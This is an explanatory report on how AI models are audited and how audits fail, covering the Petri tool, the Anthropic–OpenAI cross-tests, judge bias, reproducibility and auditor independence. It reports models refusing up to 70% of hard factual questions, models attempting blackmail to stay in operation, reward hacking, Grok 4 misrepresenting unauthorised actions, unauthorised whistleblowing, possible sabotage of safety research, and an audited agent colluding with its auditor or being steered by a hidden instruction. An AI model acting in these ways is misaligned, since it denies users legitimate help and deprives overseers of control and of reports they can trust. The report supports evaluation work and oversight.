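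None of this prevents a developer from testing 27 variants and publishing the luckiest score. Even perfectly secret questions would not help, because scores on them also depend partly on luck. Singh and colleagues therefore want Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants and see the results privately. In 2025 Arena promised to release all the votes behind its public ranking so that others could reproduce it, but in its 2026 policies it promises only "a fraction of the data".

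## Petri, an auditing tool published by a company whose models it tests

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses language models to test how other language models behave. Anthropic chose the tests, wrote the scoring rules and used both to compare its own models with its competitors'. Much like the hypothetical developer of the medical chatbot, Anthropic had the most to gain from a good result but let everyone check it. Petri's code is public, and outside teams have changed its tests, replaced the models it uses and found faults in it.

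### How Petri works

Petri stands for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions. Going by Anthropic and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, an audit runs like this:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description in plain English of a situation to try. One of the built-in seeds concerns flattery of a user who is having a manic episode.
2. A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a scene. It invents a user, writes standing instructions for the target (the model under test) and makes up tools that the target can use, such as a company's email system.
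3. The auditor talks to the target for up to 30 turns. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so the target never touches a real inbox.
4. If the target refuses or becomes suspicious, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach.
5. A judge model reads the transcript, scores it and cites the messages behind each score. The current version has 38 scoring dimensions, including deception and flattery, each on a scale from 1 to 10.

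Researchers then read the most worrying transcripts themselves.

Because the auditor improvises, two runs from the same seed produce different conversations, though average scores may be similar when an audit is repeated. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) checked this by running ordinary models, and copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed, ten times each. On Petri's "concerning" dimension, the altered copies scored higher more than 99% of the time with reliable auditors and judges, and the choice of auditor and judge made little difference. Some other dimensions failed the checks, in some cases because they had nothing to do with safety. But a model without safeguards is easy to tell from one with them, and Petri's users often want to compare models that are much more alike. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also warns that results can depend on the background material the auditor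 receives.

### Why Anthropic built it, and what it found first

Before releasing Petri, Anthropic was using automated auditors on its own models because people can't read enough conversations to cover everything a model might do. Building tests by hand means creating fake companies, emails and tools for each one, while Petri lets a researcher try an idea in minutes. Anthropic argues that no single organisation can find every way in which AI systems might fail. A developer needs these tools for its own work and knows from experience how its models go wrong. If it publishes the tools, a university group can run tests that it could not have afforded to build.

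For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. The seeds covered deception, sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), encouragement of delusions, help with harmful requests, self-preservation, power-seeking and reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but not its purpose. Anthropic published average scores on four dimensions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (best) score on the broadest dimension, "misaligned behavior", with about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly ahead of GPT-5. GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and two Gemini models did worst, at 0.42 to 0.44. Sonnet 4.5 also had the lowest scores for sycophancy and encouraging delusions.

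Anthropic's newest model, Sonnet 4.5, did best on Anthropic's own test, a result that sceptics may question. Anthropic called the results "very provisional" and said that the model often speculates about whether it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. The company also published some unflattering results. In one experiment, models working for fictional companies came across evidence of wrongdoing. Claude Opus 4.1 was the most likely to report it to outsiders without permission, and GPT-5 the least likely. Some models tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets.

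### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Anthropic had already used similar auditing agents on OpenAI's models in June and July 2025, when each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. The companies published the results together on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the tests could run.

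Anthropic's half of the exercise combined thousands of automated conversations with scenarios that its staff built by hand. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most dimensions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs or biological weapons. All the models would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if the scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong enough motive.

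OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. On difficult factual questions, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more things up.

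Each company reported that a competitor's model had beaten one of its own, which is some evidence of good faith. But each also chose its own tests and knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, so both had a reason to soften their criticism.

OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact comparisons, and both companies stressed that the scenarios were artificial. Some of the tests may also have favoured one company's models. OpenAI's testers wrote the prompts for one instruction-following test by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI then ran the same prompts on Claude. Claude may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for, so the test probably favoured it. Most of Anthropic's tests did not connect models to their tools the way OpenAI recommends, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude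 models to summarise and score the results.

OpenAI's jailbreak test shows how automatic scoring can go wrong. A program graded models' answers to about 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in roughly 20 ways. In one prompt, a landlord who despised babies, the elderly and disabled people asked how to hide this from tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused flatly, but failed Opus 4, which told the landlord to set fair criteria and apply them equally to everyone. OpenAI's staff read many such cases and concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. The errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, and they typically occurred when a model declined tactfully instead of bluntly. A grader can therefore penalise a competitor's style without anyone intending it.

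### How a judge can favour its own family

A judge model may also prefer its own answers or those of other models by the same developer. Self-preference is common but not universal. *UDA* (2025) had several large models judge the same set of answers. Compared with the other judges, one overrated its own answers by 90% and another underrated its own by 38%. The range was narrower on a second set of questions, from 56% too high to 21% too low.

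A judge model's bias towards its own answers is difficult to measure because the judge may prefer its own answer simply because that answer is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds the same difficulty in measuring bias towards a judge's whole model family. Researchers can avoid the problem by using questions with verifiable answers, but there is no answer key for whether a chatbot was manipulative. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, calls it a conflict of interest when a model evaluates a version of itself or a closely related model.

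Much of this research asks which of two answers a judge prefers. An audit like Petri depends more on how often the judge notices misbehaviour, and a small family bias there can distort a comparison. The rate that an audit reports is:

reported rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × share of clean transcripts wrongly flagged

Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of transcripts. The judge catches 90% of the rival's failures but only 60% of those from its own family, and it wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts from either. For 1,000 transcripts of each model:

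| | Rival's model | Judge's own family |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with misbehaviour | 100 | 100 |
| Failures the judge catches | 90 | 60 |
| Clean transcripts wrongly flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Total flagged | 108 | 78 |
| Reported rate | 10.8% | 7.8% |

The rival seems to misbehave almost 40% more often, although the two models actually misbehave at the same rate. The model related to the judge could misbehave in 15% of transcripts and still get the same score as the rival. Running more transcripts would only make the wrong figures more precise.

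People can correct the error by scoring a random sample of transcripts themselves. If they find that the judge catches 60% of the related model's failures and wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts, the reported failure rate of 7.8% implies a true rate of (7.8 − 2) ÷ (60 − 2) = 10%. The sample has to include transcripts that the judge passed, because reading only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not missed failures.

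Another remedy is to use several judges. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored every transcript. If all three had the bias in the example, a Claude, Gemini or GPT model would have one lenient judge and two strict ones, and its average reported rate would be 9.8%. xAI's Grok 4 would have three strict judges, because none of them is an xAI model, and its rate would be 10.8%. The panel treats Anthropic, Google and OpenAI equally but could slightly disadvantage other developers.

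### Changing the judge in a test of political bias

In November 2025, Anthropic published another open test, for political bias, and its own models were again among those tested. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The two prompts in a pair come from opposing sides, for example one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the model helped both sides equally. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.

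Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of cases, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic's models therefore came third and fourth, ahead of OpenAI's. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that OpenAI had released its own results a month earlier, in which GPT-5 was less politically biased than any previous OpenAI model. Both claims can be true because the companies used different tests and compared different models.

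To see whether the judge mattered, Anthropic repeated parts of the scoring with Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94% of the pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders on a similar task agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic also compared the overall scores that the judges gave to each model, using correlations, in which 1 means that two judges' scores rise and fall together perfectly:

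| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Acknowledging opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Anthropic concluded that the results did not depend strongly on the judge, which seems fair for large differences but less so for small ones. Sonnet 4.5 scored only five points higher than GPT-5, while the two judges disagreed about 8% of the pairs. If most of those disagreements favoured the same company, they could account for the gap. The Claude judges also agreed more with each other than with GPT-5 on every measure, although this may partly reflect technical differences in how Anthropic obtained the scores.

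GPT-5 and Claude, acting as judges, disagreed most about even-handedness when grading Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a sample of 250 prompts, explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one of them only remarked that the issue was complex. Claude graded such pairs as failures. Neither judge is related to Llama, so the disagreement looks like one about what even-handedness requires rather than a sign of favouritism.

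The test setup may have affected the results as much as the judge did. Anthropic tested its own models with the standing instructions from its Claude.ai website, which it had recently updated to ask for political even-handedness. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without such instructions. Anthropic disclosed this and acknowledged that the instructions can make an appreciable difference. Since the prompts and the grading instructions are public, anyone with access to the models can give GPT-5 similar standing instructions and see whether the gap disappears.

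### Later versions and a new owner

Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added 70 seeds to the original 111. Anthropic ran all 181 on each model with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Three judges scored each run, giving 1,086 sets of scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about equally well, and better than the other models. The GPT models were the least likely to take drastic action that nobody had asked for. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, typically by doing something without permission and then misrepresenting it. Anthropic warned that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many seeds give a model the chance to misbehave in a particular way.

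Anthropic also tried to make the scenes more believable in the new version. It rewrote many seeds by hand and added a filter that sends the auditor's writing back for redrafting if it seems implausible. Together these changes led to a median drop of 47% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. But Anthropic had also made the temptations in the more realistic scenes less obvious, and it found that some models overlooked them. A model can therefore score better simply because it didn't notice the temptation.

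With Petri 3.0, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds software for evaluating AI. Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that others would see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs now maintains Petri with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Petri 3.0 can also test a model inside the software it runs in when deployed, with the same standing instructions.

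The handover gives an outside body control over future versions, but it does not by itself change the seeds and scoring rules that Anthropic wrote. Users still have to choose the models for each role. The sample command in Meridian's documentation tests an OpenAI model with one Claude model as the auditor and another as the judge. Anyone who copies it unchanged brings back the possible bias that Petri 2.0's panel was meant to reduce.

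### How outside teams have used Petri

AISI has done some of the most thorough outside work with the tool. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether three Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The judge flagged some transcripts, but the sample that people reviewed contained only false alarms. The team found no confirmed instances of sabotage, but cautioned that a model might wait until it was confident of getting away with it.

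The AISI team found Petri's standard scenes often unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so it built its own version of the environment. When Sonnet 4.5 compared conversations from the two versions, it picked AISI's as less test-like 74% of the time. Anthropic then used the team's analysis in Petri 2.0 to separate signs of a test that come from poor scene design, which can be fixed, from those that are part of the task itself.

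AISI still depended partly on Anthropic. It used Sonnet 4.5 to audit all four models because that model had worked best in early trials, though an auditor may share blind spots with a target from its own family. Anthropic also gave the team access to its models' full reasoning, which the team did not have for GPT-5.

Other teams have moved further from Anthropic's setup. *Audit tools of the trade* reports that researchers used Petri in an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used no Anthropic model. It used GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge in 1,500 audits of each of several versions of GPT-4.1. This removes any bias towards Claude, but the judge and the target are both from OpenAI. Their shared developer matters less here than in a comparison between companies, because all the models compared are versions of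 GPT-4.1.

### What open code does not reveal

Outsiders can read Petri's seeds and scoring rules, replace the judge, and rerun the whole audit if they know which model versions and settings the original team used. They can also reject Anthropic's choices. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) kept only 101 of Petri's 173 seeds and 8 of its 38 scoring dimensions, leaving out dimensions that measured traits such as how funny a model is.

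But someone still has to decide what counts as misbehaviour. Anthropic thinks current models should generally not report their employers to outsiders, because the models often misunderstand what they see. Another auditor might count a report of serious fraud in a model's favour. A developer is also likely to test for the problems it already worries about, which it has probably worked hardest to fix. Outsiders can add seeds on other subjects only if they think of those subjects themselves.

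Open code does not show which results a company left out. Anthropic's public tool is a smaller version of the audit it runs internally, according to *Petri*, an unofficial guide to the tool.

Since Petri's seeds are public, any developer can also train or tune its model on them. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it has had many chances to learn which behaviour scores well, whether or not it has trained on the seeds. Outsiders can check for this with a held-out set of new seeds.

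Outside auditors need access from a closed model's developer to run Petri on it. Meridian Labs warns Petri's users that companies may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, which a thorough audit is likely to do.

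## What must be disclosed for another team to repeat an evaluation

Outsiders can rerun other evaluations, like Petri's, only if they know the settings, and most published results leave some of these out. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured this gap by collecting public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checking what information came with each score. The total number of results is 101,843 in the abstract and 101,955 in the main text. Most of the researchers work at universities, and one discloses support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, among other funders.

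### What published results leave out

The team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff about what they need to know before trusting a score. It then built a website that shows four signals:

- Reproducibility: does the record include the settings that another team needs to run the test again?
- Reporting completeness: how much of a 28-field form, covering matters such as the benchmark's purpose, scoring and known limitations, can the team fill in from public sources?
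- Provenance: did the developer or an outside party report the score, and what risks does the benchmark carry?
- Comparability: do different reports of the same score diverge by more than 5%, and if so, which settings differed?

The reproducibility check is deliberately minimal. For an ordinary test, the record must state the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, and the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) in an answer. For an agentic test, where the model uses tools to carry out a task, the record must also give the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The website flags any result that lacks any of these details and lists what is missing.

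| Missing information | Share of results |
|---|---|
| At least one required item | 96.5% |
| Maximum answer length | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Evaluation plan (agentic tests) | 100% |
| Limits on the run (agentic tests) | 100% |

In 180 cases, a developer and an outside evaluator both reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers disclosed none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators disclosed 16.6% of them on average.

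Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 comparisons. Some of these gaps are probably due to chance, because the researchers used the same threshold for every test, and a 5% gap is much more likely to arise by chance on 50 questions than on 5,000.

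The team collected much of its data automatically from leaderboards and evaluation software, so it may have missed settings that a developer gave elsewhere, such as in a report's appendix. But the check is also lenient, since a result can pass even if nobody outside knows the prompts or the judge model. The 3.5% that passed are therefore not necessarily reproducible.

### A checklist for the second team

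Suppose a report says that a chatbot gave harmful advice in answer to 20 of 500 prompts, a failure rate of 4%. A second team that wants to check this figure needs the following:

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test date | One product name can cover several versions, and the company may change a version without renaming it. |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | A single line telling the chatbot to refer users to a doctor could prevent most of the failures. |
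| Sampling settings, such as temperature, reasoning effort and answer length | A higher temperature makes unusual answers more likely. A low length limit can cut off a warning at the end of an answer. |
| Harness and its version | A new version may format the prompts differently or count a technical error as a failure. |
| Tools and budget | A chatbot that can search the web, or has more time to reason, may give better advice. |
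| Prompts, word for word | Small changes in wording can change the answer. |
| Scoring rule, and the judge model's version and instructions | Two teams can read the same answer and disagree about whether it is harmful. |
| Number of runs and how the team combined them | If every prompt has a 4% chance of failure on each attempt, 18% of prompts will fail at least once in five attempts. |
| Exclusions | Leaving out 100 prompts that the chatbot refused to answer would raise the rate from 4% to 5%. |
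| Raw transcripts | The second team can rescore the original answers and find out whether the scoring caused the disagreement. |

An audit report needs to include even details that look trivial, such as how long the test harness waits for an answer. In the tests behind *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), the limit was 60 seconds. The researchers found that this limit alone could make a model seem unavailable, and they withdrew a claim about accessibility because they couldn't identify the cause of the result.

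### What governments ask evaluators to record

In July 2026, government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, working through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed *Best Practice*, their joint guidance for third-party evaluators. It covers most of what another team needs to repeat an evaluation. Under the guidance, evaluators should record the model version, the exact version of their code, the prompts, the settings and the scoring rules. They should also log the tested model's answers and the AI judge's reasoning, run each question several times, and compare the judge's scores with human scores on a sample.

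The network also asks evaluators to report which company's servers ran the model. Two providers can offer the same model but let it read different amounts of text, or one may run it at lower numerical precision to save money. Evaluators should record whether the model's safeguards were on and which settings they tried and rejected. Reporting only the best of 20 prompts can inflate a score, much as private variants did on Chatbot Arena, so the network suggests adjusting prompts on one part of the questions, typically 70–80%, and reporting the score on the rest.

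Much of this guidance concerns what evaluators should keep, so a team could follow it without ever publishing its logs. Canada's AI safety institute covers publication in a companion post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, hosted by the government department ISED. The institute recommends there as much openness as safety allows and adds conflicts of interest to the list of things to disclose.

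The network's guidance also excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to act in a certain way. These tests matter in audits of behaviour and make up most of Petri's audits. Many of the practices would still apply to them, and the network plans to pay particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

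The network built on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented the draft as voluntary guidance and invited comments until 31 March 2026. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators report the uncertainty in their scores and claim no more than the benchmark measured. A list of NIST's recent updates from early December 2026 does not include a final version.

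Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft places too little emphasis on repeated runs, which it treats mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. The researchers had tested 14 models, running each task five times, and found that the same agent often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on the next. A score of 70% could describe an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks, or one that fails a different 30% every time. A company can avoid using the first agent for the tasks it fails, but it cannot do this with the second.

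The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question, and calls releasing transcripts an emerging practice. Researchers at Princeton University want more emphasis on transcripts. When they checked transcripts of simulated customer service, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores would not have revealed.

### Why results drift even with full disclosure

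Most leading models run on the servers of a developer or cloud company, which can change the models at any time. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists what may change: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), how it splits text into tokens, its default instructions, its safety filters and the software that runs it. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked several GPT models for 18 months on predictions about materials. In November 2024, a change at OpenAI shifted one model's typical error by nearly half a unit within a day.

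Recording the version name helps only if the name changes whenever the model does. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* notes that its tests could not have distinguished an unannounced update from ordinary variation between runs. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) says it is unclear how the performance of even a fixed version changes over time.

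Developers also withdraw old models, and then nobody outside the company can rerun the test. *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation* (2026) therefore treats its scores as snapshots in time. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, avoid this problem, but they did worse than the leading commercial models on that study's programming task.

Even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently. At most temperatures this randomness is deliberate. At a temperature of zero the model should always choose the likeliest next token, but its answers can still vary, partly because of rounding. Servers handle requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

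- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back down to 100.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101, because 100.8 rounds up.

Computers keep many digits when they round numbers, so rounding errors are tiny. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that repeating a prompt can change the wording of the answer, in both a hosted model and an open-weight one. It measured wording rather than meaning, so it doesn't show how often a safe answer becomes a harmful one. A second team should expect its transcripts to differ and should compare failure rates instead.

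### When two failure rates differ by chance

Suppose the second team writes 500 new prompts of the same kind and finds 30 failures. Its rate is 6%, half as high again as the original 4%. To see whether chance could explain this, we can compare the gap to its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if both teams kept drawing new prompts:

standard error = √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 500 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0138

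The gap of 0.02 is about 1.45 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 1.96 for statistical significance. If the true failure rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time, so the second result does not contradict the first.

The second test doesn't strongly confirm the first. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, so the true rate in the second test could be the same as in the first or about twice as high. Each team would need almost 1,900 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 4% and 6%. ISED wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 is not clearly better.

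The calculation changes if both teams use the same 500 prompts. Suppose 18 prompts fail both times, two fail only in the first test and 12 fail only in the second. The totals are still 20 and 30. But if the failure rate hadn't changed, the 14 prompts with different outcomes would split about evenly. A split of 12 to 2 is about 2.7 standard errors away from even, so the model, the harness or the judge probably changed. Readers can't discover this from the two totals alone, which is a good reason to publish the result for every prompt.

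### How much access, data and computing power a second team needs

A second team may have the full method and still be unable to use it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and how much of the tested model it could access. Probes with the least access received only the model's answer, while those with more also received data from its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of calculation between the question and the answer.

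How much inside access helped depended on the task. In one task, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and larger probes helped much more than inside access, because the outputs already contain the information needed. An outside team could reproduce an audit like this without the developer's help if it can make enough queries.

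In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different question. Probes given only the final answers did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries they had. They did better with access to the model's internal calculations.

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. The researchers scored the probes by how often they would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

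| Transcripts | Inside access | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None | 0.90 |
| 100 | One hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One hidden layer | 0.98 |

An outside team with 30 times as many transcripts could almost match the small inside audit, but not the large one. Access to more than one hidden layer added very little, so a developer might be able to satisfy an auditor by giving access to one layer instead of the whole model.

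An audit report should state what access the auditor had. Otherwise a second team that gets a different result can't tell whether the first team was wrong or had more access. If a developer gives inside access to only one auditor, no one else can fully reproduce the work that depends on it.

The exact scores are a poor guide to real audits because the first two tasks used small models trained on artificial data, and the third used probes trained on models that had been told to lie.

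### What changes when a test moves to a different system

When Goyal and colleagues tested their lie detectors on new kinds of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data generally made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors had learned the peculiarities of lies told on instruction. The need for access to a model's internals also varied. With only the text of the replies, the detectors scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a Mistral model, so an access rule that suits one model may be too weak for another.

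A team that moves an ordinary test to another developer's model should keep the scoring rule and the judge the same. But it may have to change how the model receives the questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model can do. Several parts of the setup need attention:

- Message format and tools. The team should connect the new model to its tools in the way its developer recommends, which most of Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models did not do.
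- System prompt. The team can test both models without one, or both with the instructions that their users get. Anthropic's test of political bias mixed the two.
- Budget. Models split text into tokens differently, so equal token limits may allow answers of different lengths.
- Tuning. If the team spent a week improving the prompts for the first model, it should make a similar effort for the second.
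- Judge. People should check its scores again on the new model's answers, because a judge that handles blunt refusals well may misread tactful ones.

The network also recommends a small trial run. If the new model scores far below its published results on the same test, the team may have set it up wrongly.

These adjustments make the comparison fairer, but they also give the team more choices, and a team that favours one model could tune it more carefully than the other. If the team discloses each change and its effect on the score, readers can check for this.

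### Keeping the questions secret

Publishing everything on the checklist can ruin a test, because developers may train on the questions. It can also spread dangerous information, such as a collection of successful jailbreaks. ISED accepts both as reasons to withhold material.

But these reasons apply mainly to questions, answers and methods of attack. They don't justify withholding the temperature or the maximum answer length, because disclosing them doesn't reveal any questions. These settings were missing from more than 90% of the results that Reuel and colleagues examined.

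Evaluators can publish their method and keep the questions secret. NIST (2026) describes a similar new programme that tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment, with common metrics and scoring. Evaluators can also explain how they wrote and checked the questions, and publish a few invented examples. However, outsiders can't find mistakes in the secret questions, as with FrontierMath.

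As a compromise, evaluators can publish some questions and hold back the rest. If a model scores 90% on the public questions and 75% on equally difficult secret ones, it was probably trained on the public ones. But developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so ISED thinks evaluators must withhold a large share to reduce the risk substantially.

Controlled access lets other auditors see the secret material under agreed conditions. ISED distinguishes three groups: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer, who may need the details to fix a flaw. A trusted body could rerun the whole test, though the public would have to take its word for the result. If the developer decides which auditors to trust, it can exclude its critics.

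Finally, a second team can write new questions from the published method. No developer can have trained on them in advance, and the team can see whether the finding extends beyond the original set. But writing good questions takes expertise, and the new set may be harder than the old one. The team can check by running several models on both sets. If all the models score about ten points lower on the new questions, the new set is probably harder, but if only one does, it may have trained on the old set.

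## Checking an audit that relies on the audited company's models and records

Two teams can agree and both be wrong, for example because they used the same judge model or the same company's logs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a way to grade audits on such weaknesses. Its September 2026 protocol is designed for AI agents that act with little supervision and also covers audits in which one agent checks another.

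### Three grades for one audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade three things from 0 to 3: who controls the auditor, what the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, and how easily someone could falsify the evidence.

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
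| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that an outside witness can vouch for |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI components, plus fixed-rule checks that others can rerun | Records from secure hardware, or with a mathematical proof |

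The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a company seeking an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. An audit gets 0 if the auditor uses the audited company's model and trusts the system's own account, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. If the auditor or the company won't disclose its components, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1. New York's definition of an independent auditor covers only the first column.

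In Ghanem and Al-Bander's main example, an agent checks a company's invoices against its orders and deliveries. They consider four faults: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that makes the agent suppress a warning, a duplicate invoice with a new payee, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret cooperation between the agent and an agent that audits it. They then calculate the chance that an audit catches and reports a fault the first agent missed. These are the results for whichever fault each audit handles worst:

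| Auditor | Auditor's technology | Records | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Same model family | Provider's logs | 0% |
| Outside firm | Same model family | Tamper-evident | 8.9% |
| Internal team | Different | Secure hardware | 51.6% |
| Outside firm | Different | Secure hardware | 77.3% |
| Regulator's appointee | Different | Provider's logs | 0% |

By these figures, a company would gain more from giving its own team different technology than from hiring an outside firm that uses the same model, but Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs instead of measuring them. They assume, for example, that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, and that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses share a cause with the first agent's. With these inputs, the internal team in the first row catches and reports 5.9% of the hidden instructions and duplicate invoices. Other plausible inputs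 give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The outside firm's 77.3% falls to 45.8% under a less generous assumption about its technology. The zeros come from the assumption that a provider's logs show no trace of the other two faults.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting faults in working agents to see whether the grades predict what auditors catch, but nobody has done this. Taiko Toeda of MOBIUS reran their calculations, and Joel Hillier of Certisyn used the protocol to grade his own company's verification service. Neither exercise measured an audit of an agent. Even in the model, the overall grade is a rough guide, since detection rates for audits with a grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

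### The chance that both systems miss a fault

The case for using different technology depends on how often the auditor and the audited system miss the same faults. Let M_A be 1 if the audited system misses a fault and 0 if it catches it, and let M_B be the same for the auditor. Their miss rates are p_A and p_B. The covariance of M_A and M_B measures how much more often they miss together than they would if their errors were independent:

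covariance = P(both miss) − p_A p_B

The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. For a variable that is always 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A)p_B(1 − p_B))

If both miss rates are 10%, this simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Out of 1,000 faults, the audited system misses 100, and the auditor's usefulness depends on how many of those it catches:

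| Correlation | Chance that both miss | Caught by the auditor, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

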